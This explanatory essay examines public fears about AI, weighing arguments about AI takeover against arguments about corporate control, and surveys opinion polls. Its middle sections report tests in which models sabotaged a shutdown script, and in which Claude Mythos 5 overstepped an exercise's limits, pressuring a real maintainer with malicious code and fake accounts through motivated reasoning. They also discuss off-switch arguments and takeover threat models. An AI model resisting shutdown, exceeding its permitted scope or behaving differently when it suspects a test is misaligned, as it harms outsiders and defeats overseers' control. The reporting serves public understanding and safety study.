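Several of these researchers consider the films a nuisance. In his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky complained that more than half the time he brought up advanced AI, people replied by mentioning *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. Screenwriters choose events because they are dramatic, so a film is not evidence about what will happen. Yudkowsky worried that people start from it anyway and then adjust too little.

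The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from technology, has a similar complaint about the evil-looking armed robots that illustrate news articles on AI risk. He jokes that such articles sum up the scenario that AI researchers do not worry about. These pictures can weaken the case for worrying about AI, because a reader who correctly concludes that chatbots are not about to become angry may also conclude that there is nothing to worry about.

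Bostrom traces the mistake to a general habit of giving human motives to things that lack them. He borrows Yudkowsky's example of old science fiction magazine covers that showed giant insect-like aliens carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists found the women attractive and did not consider whether such an alien would. Screenwriters make the same mistake when they give a machine contempt or a desire for revenge.

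Others have found the films useful. When Omohundro published a later paper, its publisher promoted it with a press release headed *Chess robots to cause Judgment Day?* and compared the danger to the plot of *The Terminator*. Killer robots may attract readers who would never open a paper on economic rationality. *AI Risk Is Like Terminator; Stop Saying It's Not*, a 2022 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the comparison is apt and that people who deny it only confuse their listeners, because they too are describing an AI that escapes human control and kills everyone.

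The defence has some force, since Skynet attacks when its operators try to switch it off. The films mislead more about consciousness and about the kind of fight to expect. Skynet sends armed robots that a small band of rebels can fight, whereas a system of the kind Bostrom describes would have strong reason to avoid open battle until it was sure to win. Finding out whether such films make audiences fear AI requires studies of viewers.

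### What tests of real systems have found

For years the argument rested on thought experiments, but its supporters can now point to tests. In 2025 Palisade Research, an American group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave several models a set of maths problems and warned them that a script would shut down the computer partway through. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs, although Palisade had told it to allow the shutdown. This looked very much like the behaviour of Omohundro's chess robot. But when two Google DeepMind researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, reran the test with instructions making clear that shutdown took priority over the maths, the sabotage disappeared. This suggests that unclear instructions, more than a drive to survive, had caused it.

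A more serious case came in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was examining the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that its testing conditions are deliberately permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters off. In 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the limits of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

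The model had written in its reasoning that the maintainer was a simulated character in the exercise. At first AISI could not tell how much to believe this. AISI's researchers were still unsure in August about when the agent had understood that its actions were real, Axios reported in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The researchers also said nobody had told the models to stay off the internet.

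In October AISI published a fuller investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recreated the situation in a simulation and added more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Even with 16 such additions, Mythos 5 continued its attack in every run. When asked directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person. The researchers then added a section to the model's notes with an instruction not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

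The model's reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated were often poor. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the software project as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the clearly invalid reasons always favoured the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue, which they call "motivated reasoning". They think the motive was probably to complete the assigned task, but admit that this is "difficult to analyse".

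The incident supports the researchers' argument that a system can act against outsiders, with no sign of malice, in pursuit of a goal that somebody gave it. It is much weaker evidence for the rest of their argument. Mythos 5 was not protecting itself from shutdown or gathering power for later use, and its task was a hacking exercise, in which it was supposed to break into things. AISI's evidence about motives also comes largely from the model's own written reasoning and answers, which may not reveal what produced its behaviour.

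More than one model behaved this way. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, while Anthropic's later Opus 5.5 never did. Opus 5.5's result could mean that developers can train the problem away, but the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that the exercise was a test of their conduct, and may have behaved well for that reason. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89 percent of runs it stated that its tools' results were fabricated.

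### Objections to the argument

Critics most often object that the argument attributes human motives to software. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, makes this objection to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The post accepts that a crafty, sentient AI bent on destroying humanity could do so, but questions whether people should reason about AI as if it had preferences. Mind Matters (2025), a website sceptical of machine minds, makes the stronger claim that computers have no goals, because "desires and goals require a sense of self".

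Omohundro has heard this charge since his earliest lectures, where some listeners stood up "red in the face" to object. He replies that his reasoning covers anything that works towards an outcome, including committees, companies, insect hives and bacteria. A company, for example, has no feelings, but it will fight a law that would close it down. Bostrom shares some of the critics' unease and dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He points out that most people file a tax return to avoid trouble, and nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

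Yudkowsky and Soares accuse the critics of the opposite error. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, on their book's website, discusses the chess champion Garry Kasparov, who lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. They guess that Kasparov expected a machine to play mechanically because he thought chess depended on intuition and imagination, but Deep Blue beat him without either. They suggest that people who assume a machine can only follow rules blindly will likewise underestimate what it can do.

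These replies answer the point about consciousness well, since a system that behaves as if it had a goal is dangerous whether or not it feels anything. They do not establish whether real AI systems behave that way consistently enough for the argument to apply.

Another objection is that engineers set a system's goals, so they can choose safe ones and rewrite them if something goes wrong. Omohundro's chess robot is one answer, because its makers chose its goal but overlooked the consequences. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the same point in Scientific American with a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. The robot cannot fetch coffee if somebody switches it off, so it has a strong incentive to disable its off switch.

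Soares goes further and denies that developers can choose the goal. "You don't get what you train for," he says on the podcast Clearer Thinking. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar and fat, which led their ancestors to eat well. Once people could manufacture food, the same taste led them to biscuits and crisps. He expects AI's helpfulness to go wrong in a similar way when systems gain new powers. The comparison has an obvious weakness, because developers can test a model and train it again, whereas evolution never checked its results against a plan. Mythos 5 gives Soares some support, since Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that its training worked better when it answered questions about harm than when it was deep in a long task. This is evidence that training can carry over badly from one setting to another, but it does not show that the model had acquired an aim of its own.

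Sceptics can also argue that no AI system has yet shown stable aims, so current systems do not much resemble the single-minded chess robot. A chatbot may give opposite opinions at different times, and will play very different characters on request. Mythos 5 condemned the attack when asked about it, but carried it out when left to work.

Omohundro predicts that capable systems will become more consistent, because inconsistency wastes resources. He gives the example of a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives in circles, using up time and fuel for no gain. A system that can improve itself has a reason to remove such flaws. Bostrom is less sure that it would remove all of them, because fixing an inconsistency may not be worth the effort if nobody is likely to exploit it.

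MIRI gives a more practical answer, that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal. A system that runs a project for months has to keep track of its aim and find ways around obstacles. AI companies are trying to build such systems because customers will pay for them. These systems are therefore likely to pursue tasks persistently, but they may still stop when the user tells them to. The takeover that Yudkowsky and Soares describe would require a system to keep pursuing an aim after the people in charge had told it to stop. Järviniemi and colleagues did not test Mythos 5 for this. In 3 of 25 runs, it disregarded the note ruling out the attack, but that note did not cancel the task.

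## The view that both pictures mislead

Some critics think Marta and Joe both misunderstand what happened at the call centre, because Joe thinks the machine has a will of its own and Marta explains everything by the owners' greed. These critics would rather ask who designed the system, what data it learned from, which laws applied to it and how long the insurer will need to make it work.

People who think both pictures mislead come from different schools of thought. The FrameWorks Institute advises campaigners on how to talk to the public about AI. Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did. Other scholars suspect that warnings of extinction help AI companies raise money and influence the law.

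### People and institutions behind the machine

*Communicating About the Social Implications of AI* (Conklin, L’Hôte and colleagues, 2021) draws on two-hour interviews that FrameWorks held with 25 members of the American public. Participants kept returning to whether AI would replace people. They expected AI to do well at work that depends on information, such as solving crimes, and badly at work that depends on care. One thought a robot looking after children was as unrealistic as "a dress made of water". Conklin and colleagues call the question of replacement a false dilemma, because people choose the data, design the system and act on its results.

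Policing is one of their examples. Suppose officers have long patrolled Black neighbourhoods more heavily than others and therefore made more arrests there. A system that learns from the arrest records will predict more crime in those neighbourhoods and send more patrols. Someone who asks only whether the machine will replace the officers, or looks only for a racist officer to blame, will miss this.

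The participants rarely blamed companies when AI did harm, attributing it instead to a glitch or a user with bad intentions. They seldom worried about surveillance either, and one suggested implanting chips in children at risk so that social workers could monitor them at all hours. These answers suggest that the public doesn't already share Marta's suspicions. However, the interviews took place before ChatGPT existed, and a sample of 25 people is too small to show how common an attitude is.

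In *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), FrameWorks describes four cultural mindsets behind such answers:

- **AI as innovation.** Technology exists to make life easier, so it is basically good. People who reason this way think of chatbots and gadgets and overlook the systems that public agencies use to score people.
- **AI versus humans.** Machines and people are rivals. This is Joe's starting point, and FrameWorks thinks it makes AI look far more independent than it is.
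- **AI as a consumer product.** Some people can afford AI and others cannot, so the only unfairness lies in who gets to buy it.
- **Bad actors, not rigged systems.** AI is an objective tool, so any harm must come from somebody who misuses it.

Marta does not quite fit the last of these, because she blames the company that bought the system, whereas people with this mindset tend to excuse companies. FrameWorks would object only if she thought kinder owners would solve the problem. Such owners could keep all 200 staff and still use software that treats some customers unfairly because of old data.

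The FrameWorks Institute tested its advice on 8,255 people between July 2022 and August 2024, according to the methods supplement it published in May 2026. In three online survey experiments, researchers randomly assigned 7,867 American adults to read one of 32 short messages or nothing, and then asked them about AI. Two messages described the people who choose the data, program the system and interpret its results. Compared with people who read nothing, readers of these messages agreed about 4 and 6 percent less that AI can work without humans.

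A message that AI "echoes" society's biases made little difference to whether people thought biased AI could do harm. When researchers added that powerful people control AI, agreement that biased AI could do harm rose by 6.5 percent. These effects are small, and with 32 messages and several outcomes for each, some differences will pass the usual threshold for statistical significance by chance.

The FrameWorks Institute now suggests telling people that "a handful of powerful companies" control how AI develops. This is close to the elite-control view, although in its own summary the Institute promises to move away from "narratives centered on corporate interests". It differs from Senators Sanders and Hawley mainly in drawing attention to arrangements that would outlast the culprits the senators name.

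### Calming the fear of takeover

FrameWorks also recommends defining AI as a computer process for finding patterns in large amounts of data. It advises campaigners to add that AI "isn't aware or conscious like humans are", but only after giving the basic definition.

Researchers first tried several definitions on 250 people, who answered the same nine questions before and after reading one. Their answers improved on average, and 21 percent said their understanding of AI had changed. But everyone read a definition, so some or all of the improvement may have come from answering the questions twice. The researchers also counted the belief that AI can develop consciousness as a misconception, although philosophers disagree about it.

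In focus groups and short interviews, some participants argued that AI thinks for itself and could one day take over human societies. When they heard that AI is not conscious, they were "seemingly reassured" and began to discuss it as a technology that people can control. This fits the experiment by Pauketat and colleagues in which people who read that an office assistant could feel also judged it more autonomous. If believing that AI has feelings makes people see it as more independent, telling them it has none should make it seem less so.

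The focus groups had only 36 participants in all, and FrameWorks does not say how many of them changed their minds. Its large survey experiments included no questions about takeover. The finding is therefore a plausible observation about conversations, but FrameWorks did not measure an effect.

Even a large effect would not show that the fear was mistaken. FrameWorks chose its messages for how they influence listeners, and a message can calm people without evidence that it is true. Saying that AI is not conscious also addresses only the fear of AI as films portray it. Omohundro's chess robot resists its owner without feeling anything, so the message does not address worries about systems of that kind.

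The definition describes a program that scores families for a child welfare office well enough, but it leaves out what matters most about an agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps by running programs, sending messages or editing files. For example, people shaped Claude Mythos 5's attack on a real software project, as FrameWorks would expect, by setting the task and switching off some of the safety filters, but none of them chose the target.

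FrameWorks can reply that it never meant the definition to be complete. It wants people to see bias in policing, welfare and medicine, and it found that fear of an AI takeover kept people from discussing it. People who believe that machines are bound to win may also see no point in making rules for them. Campaigners who want AI companies to keep agents under control have a different goal, and telling their audience that humans already control AI could undermine it.

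### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that AI is a powerful general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. They reject treating it as "a separate species", which they see in both hopeful and frightening predictions. By "normal" they mean that people should study and govern AI as they have other technologies that changed the world, not that it is harmless or dull. They expect AI's largest economic effects to take decades.

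Their main reason is that a new ability has to pass through several stages before it changes much. Narayanan illustrates these stages in slides for a World Bank talk. Researchers develop a language model, and a company turns it into a product, such as a program that helps people write code. Early users try it on simple tasks, and habits and institutions adapt only later. At the insurance company, managers would have to learn which calls the system handles badly and rewrite their procedures. Courts might have to decide who pays when the system gives a customer wrong advice. Each stage takes time and gives people a chance to influence the outcome.

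In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say that even an AI breakthrough tomorrow should not cast doubt on this argument, because the delays come from people and organisations. They point out that almost a year after ChatGPT began offering models that reason at length, fewer than 1 percent of its users used them on any given day. In 2024, about 12 percent of American doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent the year before. These figures will go out of date quickly, but they show that millions of people can have access to a capability and hardly use it.

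This argument does not rule out the inequality Marta fears. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to cause the kinds of harm that earlier technologies caused in capitalist societies, including inequality, but they dispute how quickly it will do so. If the insurer's rivals need many years to copy what it did, unions and legislators have time to respond, and owners may not gain the sudden advantage that Sanders fears.

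Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Joe more deeply. They think much of what limits an AI system is outside it, in laws, permissions and the organisations that use it, so the system can't remove those limits by improving its own design. They also think people can keep control without first giving the AI the right aims, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". A bank can stop its cashiers from emptying the vault without knowing their deepest wishes. The comparison becomes weaker as the cashier gets better than the bank at finding ways round its rules, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares expect of superhuman AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent.

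The journalist Derek Thompson agrees with Kapoor and Narayanan about jobs but not about danger. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he concludes that AI is not normal. As Kapoor and Narayanan summarise his argument in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), models acquire dangerous abilities that even their developers did not foresee. Thompson thinks this can justify stopping companies from releasing such models.

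In their answer, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers can do harm immediately, without the gradual changes a business has to make. Slow adoption therefore gives little protection against a criminal with a capable model, and the same should apply to a system that does harm without orders. Mythos 5 needed an internet connection and a task, but it did not need the software project to adopt it first.

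They rely on resilience to such dangers, meaning a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They want governments to help hospitals, schools and power grids find flaws in their software, and to screen orders for synthetic biological material. These defences work whoever the attacker is. They argue that restricting the release of models would gain only a few months, because models that anyone can download are not far behind the best ones. To keep the restrictions effective, governments would have to ban those too and take more and more control over research.

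They admit that the American government is bad at the patient work that resilience requires. But they do not object to all regulation. A reviewer for the legal journal Jotwell points out that their case against laws aimed at superintelligence does not extend to laws on deepfakes or lost jobs.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote to their guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself, with each version building a better one. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, calls the framework correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity", but is not very worried about self-improvement. Another of their essays, which they date to August 2026 in *At a glance*, reports from two case studies that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. Those studies cover only the agents available at the time, so people who accept the normal-technology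 view for call centres still have reason to watch what AI does inside the laboratories.

### Whether talk of extinction serves the industry

A company that says its product could end humanity is also saying that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, argue that large companies promote the idea of human-level AI to raise their value, and that the threat of losing control guarantees them attention from politicians and journalists. Critics add that such talk distracts from the harms AI is doing now.

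Some facts support the suspicion. Sam Altman signed a 2023 statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, while his company was building the technology. A few months later, the president of the European Commission repeated the warning to the European Parliament. Elon Musk signed a call for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and he now owns one of the leading developers.

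Warnings and praise can also appear side by side. In *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, writes that only "hubris or insanity" could make someone think the technology carries no risk, then calls building it one of the best ways for humanity to advance. Someone could sincerely believe both, but an investor might hear mainly that Anthropic is making something enormous.

Bareis and colleagues offer less evidence for the commercial part of their claim than for their criticism of researchers. They reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI and found that almost none discussed who owns the technology, what it costs or which laws govern it. Only one addressed the interests and power of large technology companies. This supports the complaint that scholars who write about takeover often treat AI as though it developed by itself. But the review did not examine company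 valuations, investors' decisions or lobbying, so it cannot show that anyone profited from the warnings.

They are also wrong to name Marc Andreessen among the people who helped bring existential risk to the centre of American policy. He is one of the main funders of the campaign for light regulation.

Many of those who warn about extinction want things that AI companies have good reason to resist. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement, helped draft California's SB 1047. The bill would have required companies to test their models for safety and made them legally liable, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Yudkowsky and Soares think everyone will die if companies build superhuman AI. Kapoor and Narayanan oppose strict limits on releasing models but acknowledge that these limits mainly burden the companies.

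This reply does not rule out a subtler version of the charge. Strict rules can cost a large company money and still help it if they cost smaller rivals more. For example, a ban on downloadable models would remove free competitors to the models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell. To show that companies use extinction talk in this way, researchers would have to compare each law a company supports with its commercial interests. An executive gives up almost nothing by signing a general statement, so a signature is weak evidence of sincerity. Support for a law that would hurt the executive's own company is better evidence.

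A person's motive for giving a warning doesn't settle whether the warning is true. A company that sells smoke alarms profits from the fear of fire, but fires still happen. The same suspicion can apply to the sceptics. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong, attributes the popularity of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay mainly to the fact that "people would like it to be true".

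### Points in dispute

The elite-control view, the self-interested-AI view and the view that both are misleading imply different expectations about the public. Their supporters do not always state these expectations, and some would accept a mixture.

| | Elite-control view | Self-interested-AI view | Both pictures mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom people fear | The owners of AI and the politicians they pay for | AI systems that escape control | A rival machine or a bad user, seldom the institutions behind them |
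| Where the fear comes from | What companies do to workers and customers | Arguments about AI's goals and tests of real systems | Old assumptions about machines, science fiction and the industry's own warnings |
| What the story does to opinion | Rallies voters against the companies | Builds support for stopping dangerous development | Hides who shapes AI and encourages resignation or badly aimed laws |

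Evidence about opinion can test what each side assumes about the public, but it cannot show which danger is real, since a majority can fear the wrong thing. Forced-choice polls would show whether people fear AI's owners or AI itself more. If many people name the companies unprompted, FrameWorks' picture of a public that blames glitches and individual users is out of date.

The origin of the fear is harder to establish, because people who already fear AI may seek out films about it. Besides running experiments with films, researchers could check whether fear rises after layoffs, an incident like the one with Mythos 5, or a well-publicised warning from an AI company.

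To measure the stories' effects, researchers would have to give one group a story about takeover, another a story about greedy owners, and a third neither. They could then ask all three groups which laws they support and whether they believe ordinary people can still influence AI. If the takeover story made readers care less about the power of companies, that would be evidence for the charge that it hides the people behind AI. If it raised support for controlling both the companies and their systems, FrameWorks would have calmed a fear that was helping its cause.

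## Which danger people fear more in opinion polls

In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, a poll released on 30 September 2026, Quinnipiac University in Connecticut asked Americans to choose between two dangers close to the ones that Marta and Joe fear. Of those polled, 52 percent were more concerned about AI "being used by humans to do harm to humanity", and 33 percent about "autonomous AI agents doing harm to humanity". Another 12 percent gave no opinion, and 2 percent volunteered that they expected no harm.

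The 19-point lead is too large to be due to chance. Quinnipiac questioned 1,202 people in September, according to Anadolu Agency's Turkish report on the poll, *ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığın varlığını tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor*. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a margin of error of 3.3 points for a March survey of 1,397 people, which implies about 3.6 points for the smaller September sample. The margin on the gap between two answers is wider, at roughly 6 points, but still far below 19.

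The 52 percent who chose "humans" do not all share Marta's view. She would choose that answer because she is thinking of the insurance company's owners. Someone who admires OpenAI but worries about fraudsters, terrorists or a hostile government would choose it too, and so would the people FrameWorks describes, who blame users rather than companies. The 33 percent are also a mixed group, because an autonomous agent can do harm by misunderstanding its orders, even if it has no goals of its own.

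### How many people hold both fears

Quinnipiac also asked about related worries separately. It found that 73 percent of Americans were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" (38 percent very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned). It also found that 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies (29 percent "not so much" and 45 percent none at all).

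At least 47 percent of respondents must have given both answers. Out of every 100, 73 are concerned about survival and 74 distrust the leaders. Even if all 27 who are unconcerned about survival distrust the leaders, the other 47 who distrust them must be concerned. The overlap could be as high as 73 percent, and it would be 54 percent if the two answers were unrelated. If sampling error had made both shares 3.6 points too high, the minimum would still be about 40 percent.

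The same calculation works for the forced choice. Since 52 + 73 − 100 = 25, at least a quarter of adults said both that they were more concerned about harmful people and that they were concerned about AI threatening human survival. They make up nearly half of those who chose "humans". Reporting the result as 52 percent against 33 would suggest two separate camps, when a large part of the bigger camp may share the smaller one's fear.

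The calculation has limits. People can distrust executives because they think them careless, without believing that they use AI to enrich themselves at others' expense. A threat to survival could also come from a terrorist who uses an obedient AI system to design a virus. And the overlap is not guaranteed among people with the strongest views. The 38 percent who were very concerned about survival and the 45 percent who had no trust at all in the leaders add up to only 83 percent, so the two groups might not overlap at all. Many of the 47 percent may therefore be only mildly worried.

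Another poll supports the same conclusion. The AP-NORC Center surveyed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said that the government should give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and about eight in ten said the same of protecting American workers, so at least about six in ten must want both. One respondent, the Minnesota truck driver Ron Theusch, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, but he also brought up *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody" (*64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, Fortune, 2026).

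### Whether people think AI can act on its own

Joe's fear looks much more common when people do not have to weigh it against Marta's. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a September 2026 poll in which most Americans worried that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Only a third of Quinnipiac's respondents chose that danger when the alternative was harm by humans.

Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) at the University of Wisconsin–Madison came closer to asking about mental models in *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*. They surveyed 2,519 American adults online in October 2025 and asked whether generative AI systems (those that produce text or images, such as ChatGPT) "can only do what humans tell them to do". About 42 percent agreed, 33 percent disagreed and 25 percent did neither. Americans were thus split over the assumption behind Marta's view, that the machine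 carries out its owner's orders.

About 65 percent also agreed that generative AI systems should be held responsible for the consequences of their decisions. This fits her view poorly, because someone who regards AI as purely its owner's tool would hold the owner responsible. But some respondents may have meant the company and not noticed that the statement was about the system.

The survey's wording may have influenced these answers. Before asking about generative AI, Eom and colleagues told respondents that it is "a tool that can produce unique and original creations". In an earlier description of AI in general, they said that some of it works without human supervision.

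### Trust in companies and who will benefit

The elite-control view is hard to measure because pollsters tend to ask about only parts of it. Some ask whether people trust companies, and others ask whether everyone will gain from AI. A person who holds the view would answer no to both, but so would many people who don't hold it.

Low trust in the people and businesses that make or use AI is the best-established finding. Only 24 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents in September had a lot of or some trust in the leaders of AI companies. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports a Gallup survey with Bentley University in which 27 percent trusted businesses a lot or some to use AI responsibly. Gallup's question covers every business that uses AI, so distrust extends well beyond the leaders of AI companies.

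Most Americans also doubt that AI will create economic gains that benefit everyone. In an Economist/YouGov poll from May 2026, 64 percent thought this unlikely and 8 percent thought it very likely, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Of those who thought it unlikely, 69 percent were pessimistic about AI's long-term effects on society, while 55 percent of those who expected everyone to benefit were optimistic. Doubts about fairness may cause the pessimism, or people who dislike AI for other reasons may also doubt its economic benefits.

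Pew Research Center asked a similar question about countries in a survey of 3,488 American adults on 22–28 June 2026. *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 51 percent said AI will widen the gap between rich and poor countries, while only 7 percent expected the gap to shrink, 16 percent expected little difference and 25 percent were not sure. People can expect such a gap without blaming anyone for it. Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley also claim that a small group is taking the gains deliberately, but neither question measured whether the public agrees.

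Most Americans do not seem to think that AI companies invented the danger. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in a September 2026 Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults, only 26 percent thought executives' warnings of extinction were a marketing stunt. Quinnipiac found that 74 percent distrust the same executives. Together, the polls suggest that many people take the warnings seriously even though they distrust the people giving them.

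### How the wording of a question affects the answer

Politico's poll also illustrates the difference between "could" and "will". About two-thirds of respondents saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, close to the 73 percent in Quinnipiac's poll who were concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten survival. But only 17 percent of Politico's respondents were "almost certain", and 22 percent put the risk at very small or none. A journalist could truthfully report that most Americans think AI may destroy humanity or that fewer than one in five think it almost certainly will. Even the 17 percent is ambiguous, because those respondents may have meant they were almost certain that AI could destroy humanity, not that it will. Landymore calls the majority "terrified", which is a stronger word than a moderate chance warrants.

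These polls also differ in other ways, so the gap between 73 and 17 percent does not measure the effect of a single word. Measuring that effect would take a survey experiment.

The answer choices matter at least as much as the question. In September, 53 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents said that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 34 percent said more good than harm. When Gallup let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, 52 percent did, and only 39 percent said more harm. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, reports the same 39 percent from a survey that also offered a middle answer. It asked 1,320 adults in June and July about AI's effect on the country over ten years.

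Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 16 percent of respondents chose "not sure" when asked in February 2026 whether AI was advancing too quickly. The share who answered "too quickly" was almost identical to the share who answered "too fast" in AP-NORC's poll, so the "not sure" option seems to have drawn mostly people who would otherwise have called the pace about right or too slow.

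| Poll | Question | Negative answer | Middle answer | Positive answer | Not sure or no opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | More harm or more good in daily life | 53% | Not offered | 34% | 13% |
| Gallup, 2026 | More harm or more good | 39% | 52% | 9% | – |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | Effect on the US over ten years | 39% | 35% | 18% | 8% |
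| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | Speed of AI's advance | 63% too quickly | 19% about right | 2% too slowly | 16% |
| AP-NORC, in Labow, September 2026 | Speed of AI's development | 64% too fast | 27% about right | 8% too slow | – |

The number of options also affected answers about a pause. Politico found that 48 percent of Americans thought AI was now advanced enough for developers to pause. When Quinnipiac offered four policies, only 30 percent chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47 percent, the largest group, chose to slow down. Some supporters of Politico's pause would probably have chosen a slowdown if the poll had offered it.

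When pollsters supply a list of dangers, people can only respond to what is on it. Annenberg asked about AI's effect on 13 areas of life. Respondents most often expected a negative effect on personal privacy (69 percent), followed by children's safety online (61 percent) and jobs (58 percent). They most often expected a positive effect on medical research (57 percent). The list did not include loss of control over AI, so the results don't show how many people fear it. Annenberg warns against treating the 13 areas as a ranking, because it asked about seven in the spring and six in the summer.

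People also express more worry about AI's effects on society than on themselves. In the Wisconsin survey, 49 percent saw AI as very or extremely risky for society, but only 24 percent saw it as that risky for themselves. Quinnipiac found a similar gap in March. About 70 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, while 30 percent of those with jobs were concerned that it might make their own obsolete.

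### What has changed since 2023

Gallup first asked Americans in 2023 whether AI does more harm than good, and 40 percent said it did. That share fell to 31 percent in 2025 and rose to 39 percent in 2026. The recent rise would look like the start of a backlash without the 2023 result, but it only brought the share back to about where it began.

Young adults' views have changed much more than the overall figure. Among people aged 18 to 29, the share who see more harm than good fell from 30 percent in 2023 to 27 percent in 2024, then rose to 36 percent in 2025 and 47 percent in 2026. This group is about a fifth of the adult population, so its 17-point rise since 2023 should have raised the national figure by more than 3 points. The national figure instead fell by a point, so older adults must on average have become about 5 points less negative over the same period.

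When Gallup began asking in 2023, 75 percent of Americans thought AI would reduce the number of jobs over ten years. The figure was the same in 2024, dipped to 73 percent in 2025, and rose to 79 percent in 2026. Trust in businesses fell from 31 to 27 percent in the last year but remains somewhat higher than in 2023 and 2024. In a Fox News poll before the 2026 midterm elections, 63 percent of registered voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, about as many as in 2023.

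Quinnipiac's figures start later and rise more steeply. In April 2025, 44 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and by March 2026, 55 percent did. The share without an opinion fell from 18 to 11 percent, which matches much of that increase. The September poll, which found 53 percent, followed public warnings about rogue AI agents. That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading American companies to slow down together. If those events made Americans more afraid of AI in general, the increase was too small for the poll to detect, or it faded quickly.

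Fear that AI will end humanity has grown among liberals but not among conservatives. In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61 percent for liberals and 44 percent for conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

Opinion on local issues can also change quickly. Annenberg interviewed the same 1,241 people in February or March 2026 and again in June or July. Opposition to new data centres in respondents' own areas rose from 49 to 61 percent, while the share who expected AI to be bad for the country went from 42 to 39 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In Quinnipiac's March poll, opponents of a local data centre mostly cited electricity costs (72 percent) and water use (64 percent), though they were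 choosing from a list of three reasons. Residents who oppose a data centre over power bills may be angry with the company that wants to build it without having any opinion about AI takeover.

These trends don't show whether people have shifted from one fear to the other. Quinnipiac's March release did not include the choice between humans and agents or the question on survival, so its September results are its first on both.

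### Differences by party, age and education

Democrats tend to worry more about AI than Republicans do, especially when pollsters ask about strong concern. In an Economist/YouGov poll of 18–21 September 2026, 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). In Quinnipiac's March poll, 49 percent of Democrats and 28 percent of Republicans were very concerned about AI. Adding those who were somewhat concerned narrows the gap, to 89 percent of Democrats and 78 percent of Republicans.

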